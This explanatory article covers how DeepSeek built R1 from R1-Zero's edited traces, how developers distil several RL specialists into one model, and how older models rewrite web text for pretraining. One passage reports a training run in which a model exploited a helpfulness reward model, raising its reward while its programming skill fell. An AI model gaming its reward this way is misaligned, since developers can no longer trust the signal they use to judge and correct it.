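To make the cold-start data, DeepSeek collected thousands of varied problems and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which was high enough for the attempts to differ. Programs then threw out attempts with wrong answers, repetitive text or mixed languages. For mathematics, an algebra library checked whether two differently written expressions were equal.

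Human annotators rewrote some of the surviving traces in a more natural, conversational style. Using these as examples, a language model rewrote others, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, translated passages in other languages into the language of the question. It also wrote a clean solution to follow each trace, under instructions not to add reasoning that the trace did not contain. For trivial sums such as 1 + 1, V3 wrote the whole response to keep it short.

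Older models also helped build the verifier. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their tests, so it had DeepSeek-V2.5, V3's predecessor, write programs to generate candidate tests. It discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, then selected from the rest the tests that caught incorrect submissions.

DeepSeek did this editing mainly for commercial reasons. It believed that users prefer reasoning in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects design choices, not humanlike intelligence. It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw traces may have had potential that human habits of reasoning restrict. If so, the rewriting made R1 easier to read but somewhat less capable.

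These details took time to come out. The January paper listed several ways of collecting cold-start data but not how much data came from each, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, noted that the exact composition was unknown. Lambert puts the set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek says it had thousands.

### From cold start to finished model

R1's training had four stages, and DeepSeek reports scores for the model at the end of each:

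1. **Dev1.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start data.
2. **Dev2.** It trained Dev1 with RL on reasoning problems, much as it had trained R1-Zero.
3. **Dev3.** It had Dev2 write a much larger set of reasoning examples, added general ones, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it afresh on the combined set.
4. **R1.** It trained Dev3 with RL, this time on general requests as well as reasoning problems.

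The RL that produced Dev2 included a new reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language stayed consistent and maths scores stayed about the same, but programming scores fell slightly. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

To make the data for Dev3, DeepSeek used rejection sampling on Dev2's attempts. Where fixed rules could not check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and came largely from V3's training data and methods. The full set averaged 5,355 tokens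 per example, or about 4.3 billion in total.

In the last stage, rules still graded the reasoning problems, while trained reward models graded general answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek had avoided such reward models for R1-Zero, and in one run it saw a model exploit one. The helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on contest programming fell.

R1-Zero influenced the finished R1 indirectly. R1-Zero's traces were used to train Dev1, which became Dev2 through RL, and Dev2 then generated the reasoning examples for Dev3. Dev3's training started again from V3-Base, so it inherited none of the weights trained on R1-Zero's traces, and anything it took from R1-Zero came through Dev2's text.

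### What changed at each stage

The table gives some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report, along with the results on hard LiveCodeBench problems from *DeepSeek-R1*. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its participants, and LiveCodeBench collects recent contest problems. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to general requests over a reference model's.

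| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.1% | 23.2% | 30.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
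| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Dev1 shows the effect of the edited traces most directly because it had no RL of its own. V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of R1-Zero's training. Training the same base model on a few thousand examples raised its score to 59.0%, which is about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made over thousands of RL updates. The examples passed on much of R1-Zero's skill at mathematics, although some of the gain may come from learning to lay out an answer properly, and V3 and human annotators had also worked on the examples.

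Dev1 did better than R1-Zero at contest programming. Its Codeforces rating was 90 points higher, and it solved more of the hard LiveCodeBench problems. A student model that trains only on its teacher's successful attempts can outperform the teacher. But Dev1 did worse on practical software work, solving 39.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, compared with 43.2% for R1-Zero.

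Dev1 also followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, and the AlpacaEval judge preferred its answers about twice as often. These gains are very unlikely to have come from R1-Zero's outputs, since R1-Zero did poorly on both measures. They more likely came from the editing by people and V3.

RL then raised Dev2 above Dev1 on every test in the table, but Dev2 still trailed R1-Zero on AIME. DeepSeek's January paper credits the carefully designed cold-start data with better performance than R1-Zero. Dev2's AIME score of 74.0% is higher than the 71.0% reported for R1-Zero in that paper, but lower than the revised 77.9%. The claim holds for contest programming but not for the two mathematics contests or GPQA.

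The step from Dev2 to Dev3 comes closest here to testing whether a student can surpass a teacher of the same size. Dev2 wrote the reasoning examples, and Dev3 learned from them without any RL. Dev3 scored higher on 13 of the 20 benchmarks that Guo and colleagues report, including AIME, where it led by 4.1 points. It did worse on some knowledge tests, falling from 91.9% to 86.4% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Dev3 also trained on the 200,000 general examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Dev2's outputs. Guo and colleagues credit the general examples, along with new software-engineering data, for Dev3's largest gain, from 25.6% to 44.8% on a test of editing code in several programming languages.

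The last round of RL mostly improved general answers, though the Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points. R1 outperformed 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, compared with 80.4% for R1-Zero.

On AIME, the whole pipeline added only 1.9 points to R1-Zero's score. Guo and colleagues mark R1's result as statistically significant, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is about half a problem. When DeepSeek took each model's most common answer to each problem across many attempts, both models scored 86.7%. On this contest, at least, the extra training gave R1 little beyond what voting could already get from R1-Zero.

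R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA or CNMO, and both gaps are statistically significant. The rewriting of the traces, the language reward, and a lower length limit may each have contributed. DeepSeek let R1-Zero's responses grow to as many as 65,536 tokens late in training, but capped R1's at 32,768 in its first round of RL. DeepSeek did not test which of these factors mattered.

R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1, the best public model on reasoning tests, but did not clearly advance the frontier. o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, practically the same as R1, and was slightly ahead on Codeforces and about four points ahead on GPQA. Leaked test problems probably did not inflate R1's scores by much, since R1 also solved 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

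### Why the traces' share of the credit is unknown

DeepSeek changed many things at once between R1-Zero and R1. R1 had its own two rounds of RL, new kinds of reward, a wider range of prompts, human editing of its first training examples, and 200,000 examples of general data. Any of these could have produced part of the improvement.

DeepSeek does not report either of two experiments that could have isolated the effect of R1-Zero's traces. In the first, it would have run the same pipeline with cold-start data from another source, such as human experts or V3, and compared the results. In the second, it would have kept training R1-Zero with RL for as long as it trained R1. If R1-Zero had then reached a similar Codeforces rating, its traces would have helped with readability and speed, but not with the final level of skill.

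According to DeepSeek, RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) do different jobs. RL lets a model discover ways of reasoning that human examples would not show it. SFT covers tasks such as creative writing, where no reliable reward exists and RL alone would lead the model to exploit a bad one. The stage results fit this account, since R1-Zero was strong at mathematics and weak at general requests. But they are equally consistent with the possibility that cold-start data from another source would have worked as well.

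Outsiders can only partly fill the gap. DeepSeek released the weights of both R1-Zero and R1, so another laboratory could generate new traces from R1-Zero and run the missing comparison, if it were willing to pay for several rounds of training on a 671-billion-parameter model. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a response to the *Nature* article by a researcher in AI governance, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

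### A cleaner comparison on a smaller model

DeepSeek compared distillation directly with RL on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples it had made for Dev3, without any RL.

The copy trained by RL scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the distilled copy scored 72.6%. Their scores were 40.2% and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, and 55.0% and 62.1% on GPQA. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the RL copy's AIME score to 60.0%, still well below the distilled copy's score from single attempts.

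Both copies started from the same base model, so the difference must come from how DeepSeek trained them. The result supports the narrow conclusion that when a much stronger model already exists, a smaller one learns more from that model's solutions than from its own trial and error, at least with this amount of RL. The distilled copy still scored below R1 on every test DeepSeek reports for both. A company training its strongest model has no stronger model of its own to use as a teacher, so the experiment provides little evidence about that case.

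How much a student model learns from the examples also depends on the student. DeepSeek calls the 32-billion-parameter model a distillation of R1, but Dev2 wrote the reasoning examples. Dev2 scored 74.0% on AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter student came close to that. V3-Base reached 78.1% as Dev3, while a student with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The reasoning in the examples was the same for every student, so a stronger base model apparently learns more from it.

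DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is "both economical and effective", but that progress beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. Its early failures with small models support this view, because RL produced little to distil until the base model was good enough. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek found that RL on the distilled models brought significant further gains, though it published no scores for these gains.

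### The exchange with DeepSeek-V3

V3 and R1 were built on the same base model, and each helped to train the other. V3 edited the cold-start traces for the R1 that DeepSeek released, judged some of its answers and supplied much of its general data. Earlier, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which came out a month before R1, "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" had generated reasoning data for V3's post-training. The report does not identify the version.

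V3 cannot have been the source of R1's skill at mathematics, since it scored only 39.2% on AIME 2024. It rewrote correct solutions and compared answers with references. Both tasks take less ability than solving the problems, so a weaker model can still improve a stronger one's training data.

DeepSeek did not want V3 to copy the internal R1 model too closely, because R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, and it overthought easy questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or code. Each expert learned from ordinary answers and from R1's answers to the same problems, which came with an extra prompt asking for reflection and checking. After hundreds of RL steps, the expert used patterns from R1's answers even without that prompt. DeepSeek then sampled answers from the experts and kept the good ones as training data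 for V3. DeepSeek used specialist teachers again, in a larger role, for DeepSeek-V4.

Unlike the R1 paper, the V3 report includes a test with and without the teacher's data, though on the older V2.5. DeepSeek trained one version of V2.5 on short reasoning examples and another on answers from the experts that had learned from R1:

| V2.5 trained on | LiveCodeBench score | Average length (tokens) | MATH-500 score | Average length (tokens) |
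|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning examples | 31.1% | 718 | 74.6% | 769 |
| Data distilled from R1 | 37.4% | 783 | 83.2% | 1,510 |

On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the distilled version wrote answers nearly twice as long, so some of its 8.6-point gain may come from spending more tokens on each problem. Length is a weaker explanation for its 6.3-point gain on LiveCodeBench, where answers grew by only 9%, so the distilled version seems to have also learned to reason better about programming.

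This is good evidence that an R1 model's output improved another DeepSeek model. As in the Qwen experiment, though, the student started out weaker than its teacher. DeepSeek also credits distillation for V3's strong results in mathematics and contest programming, but it did not publish the same comparison for V3.

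## How are several specialist models distilled into one?

DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain to produce training data for V3. In 2026, several developers trained copies of one model as specialists in different domains with reinforcement learning (RL), then had all the copies teach a single student of the same size, which became the released model. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) lists Xiaomi, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Kimi team among the developers that do this. In published tests, the best versions of the method produce a student that performs nearly as well as each specialist in its own domain and occasionally better. Simpler versions have lost more than half of the specialists' gains.

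### Why developers train specialists separately

A developer could instead put every kind of problem into one RL run, or train on one domain after another. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a very small language model, says that updates from different domains may compete in a mixed run, and that the result of training in sequence may depend on the order of the domains. According to Hugging Face, skills gained in one RL stage tend to decay during the next. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) found that a single RL run did not easily produce a model that was good at every domain, even when the balance of domains was carefully tuned.

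There are also practical reasons to train specialists separately. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by the South Korean company Motif Technologies, describes RL tasks with 13 kinds of verifier. Some tasks let the model work in a computer terminal for up to an hour, while others only need a program to compare two formulas. The rewards also differ. On hard factual questions, the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. In Korean conversation, a good answer earns the most if it is between 512 and 1,023 tokens long. Rewarding the model for declining makes sense when it lacks a fact, but could teach it to give up on a maths problem that it would have solved by thinking longer. Motif Technologies therefore grouped the tasks into six separate RL runs, so that a problem in one would not spread to the others.

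### How a specialist teaches the student

The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each training prompt carries a domain label, and the specialist for that domain scores every token of the student's response. According to Song and Zheng, the specialists and the student all start from the same fine-tuned model in the version that Ma and colleagues studied.

At each position, training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's probabilities $p$ and the specialist's probabilities $q$:

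$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that only two tokens could come next, "so" and "but". The student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx -0.24+0.55=0.31$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the student writes "so", that token's score is $\log(0.9/0.6)\approx+0.41$, and training makes "so" more likely. If it writes "but", the score is $\log(0.1/0.4)\approx-1.39$, and training makes "but" less likely. The student writes "so" 60% of the time, so its average score is −0.31. Raising the average score to zero is the same as reducing the divergence to zero.

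The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. When a student is trained to copy a teacher's text, the weights are the teacher's probabilities instead. The reverse form strongly penalises the student for writing what the specialist would not, but barely penalises it for leaving out some of what the specialist would write. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, presents this as an advantage for merging, because it concentrates the student on continuations in which the specialist is confident.

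RL with an answer key gives only one reward per attempt, so GRPO discourages every token in a wrong attempt, even those in correct steps. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares this to learning chess only from wins and losses. It compares copying a teacher's text to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner would rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

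Scoring every token saves compute. Hugging Face reports that Thinking Machines matched its RL baseline with a fraction of the compute, much as Alibaba did when it distilled a large Qwen3 model into small ones. But a developer that merges specialists must first train them with RL, so distillation saves compute only when combining their skills.

The per-token scores are also a simplification, because a token can lead the student into a bad line of reasoning many sentences later. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact training signal that also scores each token on later disagreements with the teacher. In practice, developers usually drop those later terms and score each token only on the disagreement at its own position.

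### One token or the whole vocabulary

Developers can estimate the divergence from the one token the student wrote, or compute it exactly over every token in the vocabulary. In the "so" and "but" example, the exact calculation raises the student's raw score for "so" by 0.43 and lowers its raw score for "but" by the same amount, before the learning rate scales both changes. The estimate moves the scores in the same directions, but by 0.16 if the student wrote "so" and by 0.83 if it wrote "but". These changes average 0.43 over many samples, but any single update is either less than half that size or nearly twice it.

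A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so the exact calculation needs far more memory. For Solar Open 2, the specialist's probabilities for one small batch would take about 26 gigabytes. Upstage instead stores the 4,096 numbers that the specialist computes at each token position just before its final layer, then rebuilds the probabilities from them a piece at a time. Because the vocabulary has 196,608 tokens, this takes 1/48 of the space.

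### What DeepSeek did for V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek largely kept the post-training pipeline of its previous model, V3.2, but replaced its mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

To make each specialist, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on data from one domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks or instruction following. It then trained the model further with GRPO, using rewards designed for that domain. More than ten of these specialists taught the final student. If specialist $i$ has probabilities $q_i$ and weight $w_i$, the student minimises

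$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_i)$$

The weights reflect how important each specialist is. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from whichever specialist suits the task, such as the maths specialist on a maths problem. If specialists with different habits all taught the same response, the student would learn a compromise. Song and Zheng cite an analysis showing that, with reverse KL, this compromise is the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if one teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an equally weighted teacher gives them 1% and 99%, the student would aim for about 23% and 77%.

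DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the length limit and the penalty for long answers during RL. The student learned to switch between these modes according to the format of the response and, for the longest mode, an added instruction. On the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics contest, V4-Pro scored 31.7% when it answered without reasoning first and 95.2% at maximum effort. One set of weights can therefore hold behaviours that would conflict if used at once.

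When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek had the model being trained grade attempts against a written rubric, and used RL to improve both its grading and its answers. These grades influenced the specialists, and affected the final student only through the specialists' probabilities.

To merge the specialists, DeepSeek used the exact calculation over the whole vocabulary, because it found that estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. It kept the specialists' weights in central storage and loaded them when needed. It also sorted the training examples by teacher, so that it loaded each specialist's final layer only once per batch.

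At maximum effort, V4-Pro had a Codeforces rating of 3,206, above the ratings DeepSeek lists for GPT-5.4 (3,168) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3,052). It scored lower than both on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek estimated that its reasoning was about three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek states that the merge practically avoids the losses common in mixed RL and in averaging models' weights. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because V4 also had a new architecture and base model, and DeepSeek's main results compare it with rival models rather than its own specialists.

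### How other developers' recipes differ

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, named the method. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes domain specialists that score only the token the student wrote. To each score, Xiaomi by default adds a second signal based on whether the whole attempt succeeded, so that the student learns from the verifier as well as from the specialist. *MiMo-V2-Flash* and the other published designs differ mainly in two choices:

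| Model | Teachers | What the specialist scores at each position | Reward for the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Whole vocabulary | Not part of the published formula |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | A specialist for each domain | The token written | Added by default |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Whole vocabulary | None |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | The token written | None |

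Upstage left out the final reward partly to save compute. GRPO must compare several attempts at the same prompt, whereas distillation needs only one. A developer that would have used eight attempts per prompt can therefore cover eight times as many prompts with the same amount of generated text. Upstage also argues that the specialists already learned from the reward during their own RL, so adding it again would be largely redundant.

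Specialists can be trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as RL. Six of Motif 3's seven teachers came from RL, but the software-engineering teacher was trained with SFT on successful solutions from other runs. Specialisation can also follow mixed RL. Upstage first trained Solar Open 2 on many domains together, then made the specialists from the resulting model.

Other developers use the same per-token scoring with different teachers. According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's developers trained it through several RL stages in sequence, then distilled from an earlier version of the model to recover skills that later stages had eroded. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also used an earlier version of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

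Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, is its own teacher. Cursor adds a hint describing the desired behaviour to the prompt, then trains the model to match, without the hint, the probabilities it produces with the hint. This is a form of amplification, because the teacher has information that the student lacks. After training, the model should behave as though it had the hint.

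### Why a sibling can teach better than a stronger model

Using specialists no larger than the student may help. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of teacher for students with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One was a sibling, a model of the same size as the student that had been through further RL. The other was larger and had higher benchmark scores. The students learned a lot from their siblings and very little from the larger models.

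Hong and colleagues measured how each teacher corrected the student. The siblings' strongest corrections tended to come at the start of sentences and at points that determined what the model did next, such as checking a step, while the larger teachers' fell more often on technical details in the middle of sentences, such as digits or recalled facts.

They then split the squared size of the student's average update into three factors, $P\times A\times C$. $P$ is how much change the teacher's signal calls for, $A$ is how strongly the student's weights respond to that signal, and $C$ is how well the updates from different positions agree. The student can therefore learn little from a teacher whose outputs differ greatly from its own, if its weights barely respond or the updates cancel out.

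A weak student can also get worse, because an update that brings it closer to the teacher at one position changes what it writes elsewhere, and it may drift into incoherent text that the teacher cannot usefully correct. Training the student first on text written by the teacher reduced this problem, even when it did little to improve accuracy right away. After enough of this training, on-policy distillation substantially improved the student's results on AIME problems, including the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

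### Does the student match its specialists?

Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2-Flash's merged student matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most domains, judging by one mathematics test and one programming test. Liang and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou give a fuller comparison. They started from a model based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained six specialists, each with large-scale SFT followed by RL.

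Training on this scale moved the specialists a long way from the student. At each position, Liang and colleagues compared the 32 tokens that the student thought most likely with the 32 that the specialist thought most likely. In general reasoning, only 68.8% of them overlapped. Plain multi-teacher distillation worked poorly in these conditions and recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain over the starting model. Their improved recipe recovered 97%. It made several changes:

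- The student started from the average of its own weights and all six specialists' weights, which raised the overlap in general reasoning to 75.3%.
- It trained mostly on questions that a specialist answered better than the original student.
- Every specialist had equal influence, however long the responses in its domain were.
- A frozen copy of the student's starting point acted as an extra teacher, to keep it from losing existing skills.
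- A short final stage merged in and retrained on the specialists whose skills still lagged.

The table gives each specialist's score in its own domain, next to the scores of the single models:

| Domain | Starting model | Specialist | Plain distillation | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.9 | 74.6 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
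| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Average | 70.1 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

With the improved recipe, one model did almost as well as six specialists, each tested only in its own subject. It clearly beat one of them, the perception specialist, by 1.3 points. Plain distillation made the student worse at agentic business tasks.

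If a distilled student beats a specialist on one group of tests, that is only weak evidence that distillation creates new ability. Liang and colleagues also merged the models' weights using a formula called TIES, without further training. The merged model scored 83.1 in business understanding, higher than the specialist and both distilled students. The specialists are evidently not at the limit of what a model of this size can do, so a student may sometimes outscore one by combining skills from several domains, or by chance.

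### When one specialist drowns out the others

In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a merged student, taught by three specialists, with students taught by only one of them. If the merged student does not score higher, there is little point in using the other two specialists. The researchers trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion, 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, and averaged the results on six public benchmarks.

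At every size, the merged student scored below the best single-specialist student, which was always the one taught by the coding specialist. The scores were 58.4% against 58.5% at 9 billion parameters, 50.3% against 50.9% at 4 billion, and 26.6% against 28.8% at 2 billion. The comparison slightly favours the single-specialist student, because Li and colleagues picked the best one by its scores on these same benchmarks. But the merged student also gained nothing in mathematics over the model it started from when both could write answers of up to 16,384 tokens, even though a student taught by the mathematics specialist alone did gain.

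The specialists' scores differed in size, which skewed the combined update. In the first batch of training, the instruction-following specialist's scores were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as all the specialists' scores combined, while the mathematics specialist's scores were about half as spread out. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction following accounted for 94% of the combined update at the start, even though the loss weighted every domain equally.

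Li and colleagues' fix is to rescale the scores. For each domain $d$, they measure the standard deviation of its scores, $\sigma_d$, and that of all the scores together, $\sigma_{\text{all}}$. They then multiply every score in the domain by

$$w_d=\frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d}$$

with limits of 0.25 and 4. If a domain's scores are half as spread out as the whole batch, they double. If they are three times as spread out, they shrink to a third. The signs do not change, so a specialist still encourages and discourages the same tokens.

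Rescaling raised the merged student's average by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The merged student then beat the best single-specialist student at every size, although some of these leads were small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from reducing the weight on instruction following. Increasing only the weight on mathematics gave about half the benefit at 4 billion parameters and little at 2 billion. Fixed weights of 2 for mathematics, 1 for code and 0.25 for instruction following worked about as well as the formula in the two larger models, but Li and colleagues chose those weights after seeing what the formula produced.

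These are the full results at 4 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.2 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| Each specialist in its own domain | 54.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Student of the coding specialist | 52.2 | 46.8 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Plain merged student | 50.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| Merged student with rescaling | 54.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
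| Specialists' weights combined directly | 53.8 | 44.4 | 61.4 | 53.2 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 55.6 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

Even with rescaling, the merged student stayed below every specialist in its own domain.

### Simpler ways to merge

The last two rows of that table weaken the case for on-policy distillation. The first is task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes RL made in each specialist to the original model. It needs no further training, yet it beat the rescaled student at all three sizes. The second, ordinary SFT on answers written by the specialists, did better still, and at 4 billion parameters it beat the specialists themselves in mathematics and code. The comparison was unequal because the specialists' answers could be up to twice as long as the responses the on-policy students wrote in training. But the SFT result shows that a student can surpass its specialists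 without per-token scoring.

Liang and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, SFT on the specialists' correct answers recovered only 11% of the specialists' gain, and the best way of merging weights recovered 42%. They attribute the difference to how much training had changed the specialists. RL in a single domain usually changes a model only a little, so the specialists remain similar and almost any way of combining them works. Large-scale SFT before RL changes them much more, so the simple methods fail.

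Other results fit this explanation only partly. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study by Xie and colleagues of text specialists that shared a base model, in which well-tuned training on the specialists' answers matched on-policy distillation. Merging the specialists' weights also recovered most of the gain. But the paper also cites a study in which an even average of text specialists' weights closed less than half of the gap, and reports that its own average of specialists in image and text tasks closed 67%. Several teams now average the weights first and then distil.

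DeepSeek's preference for distillation over averaging is therefore plausible for V4, whose specialists each went through their own SFT and RL, but it is not a general rule.

### Going past the teacher

On-policy distillation alone trains the student only to match its teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash's training adds a reward for successful attempts, which the student can receive even on problems that the specialist gets wrong. Upstage acknowledges that such a reward could let the student surpass its teacher, but leaves it out because it aims only to match the specialists.

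Yang and colleagues propose another way. They show that on-policy distillation is mathematically a kind of RL. The reward for a response is how much more likely the teacher is to write it than some reference model, and there is a penalty for drifting away from that reference. Ordinary distillation gives the two equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number $\lambda$, and the student's ideal probabilities $p$ then satisfy

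$$\log p=\log q+(\lambda-1)(\log q-\log p_{\text{ref}})+\text{constant}$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a specialist, the natural reference is the model as it was before RL, so the term in brackets is what RL changed. With $\lambda=1$, the student copies the specialist. With $\lambda$ above 1, it goes further in the same direction.

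Suppose RL raised a token's probability from 60% to 90% and lowered the only alternative from 40% to 10%. With $\lambda=1.5$, the student's targets are about 96% and 4%. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are about 79% and 21%, which is between the original model's probabilities and the specialist's.

Yang and colleagues tested this with mathematics and coding specialists made from Qwen3-4B. Only their method consistently produced a single student that was better than all of the specialists, averaged over four mathematics and three coding benchmarks. SFT, ordinary on-policy distillation and a similar extrapolation of the weights did not. This is the most direct evidence that merging can produce a student better than its teachers.

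The method assumes that RL moved the specialist in the right direction and stopped too early. If RL taught the specialist a mistake, the student will make it more often. Continuing the specialists' RL could also move them further in the same direction, so for a frontier model, extrapolation should be compared with using the same compute for more RL. A 4-billion-parameter model that started well below the frontier probably had more easy gains left than the strongest models do.

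These tests also score each skill separately, which may understate the value of merging. A specialist in mathematics and one in programming might both fail at a task that needs difficult mathematics inside a large program, but the merged student might succeed. Success on such tasks could show an advance in capability even if the student never beats either specialist in its own subject.

Xiaomi plans to repeat the process over several rounds, with teachers and students improving each other. The merged student would then help produce the next set of specialists, much like the network in expert iteration, and its value would depend partly on how good those specialists could become.

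## How does one model generation supply training data for the next?

DeepSeek's specialists started from the same base model as the student they taught, but a new generation usually starts with a new base model trained from random weights. That model can learn from older models only through text they wrote, text they selected, or their token probabilities. Developers now supply all three during pretraining and mid-training, well before the stage where R1 learned from R1-Zero.

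In open experiments, training on older models' output makes new models better, and the benefit of adding reasoning data early remains after reinforcement learning (RL). A weaker model is sometimes a better source than the strongest one, and for some kinds of text a very small model is enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that other models help prepare their training data, but they have said little about how much difference this makes.

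### Rewriting the web

Good web text is limited, and rewriting gets more training material out of it. A developer gives an older model a web page and asks for the same content in a different form. A page about baking might become a list of questions and answers, or a word problem about scaling up a recipe.

The data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion similar text in other languages, and 0.8 trillion code. The report cites the finished models' benchmark scores as evidence that the data worked, but those scores also reflect everything else about the models.

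In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rewriting. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores across 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on high-quality web pages scored 11.8. The score rose to 15.3 when half of the training text was mathematical word problems that Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had made from pages in the same collection. Rewriting pages as tables gave 14.8, as question lists 14.5, and as tutorials 14.3. Plain summaries gave 13.0, less than the 13.8 from the best ordinary web dataset without rewriting.

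They then varied the size of both the student and the Gemma model that wrote the word problems:

| Student's parameters | 270M writer | 1B writer | 4B writer | 12B writer | 27B writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

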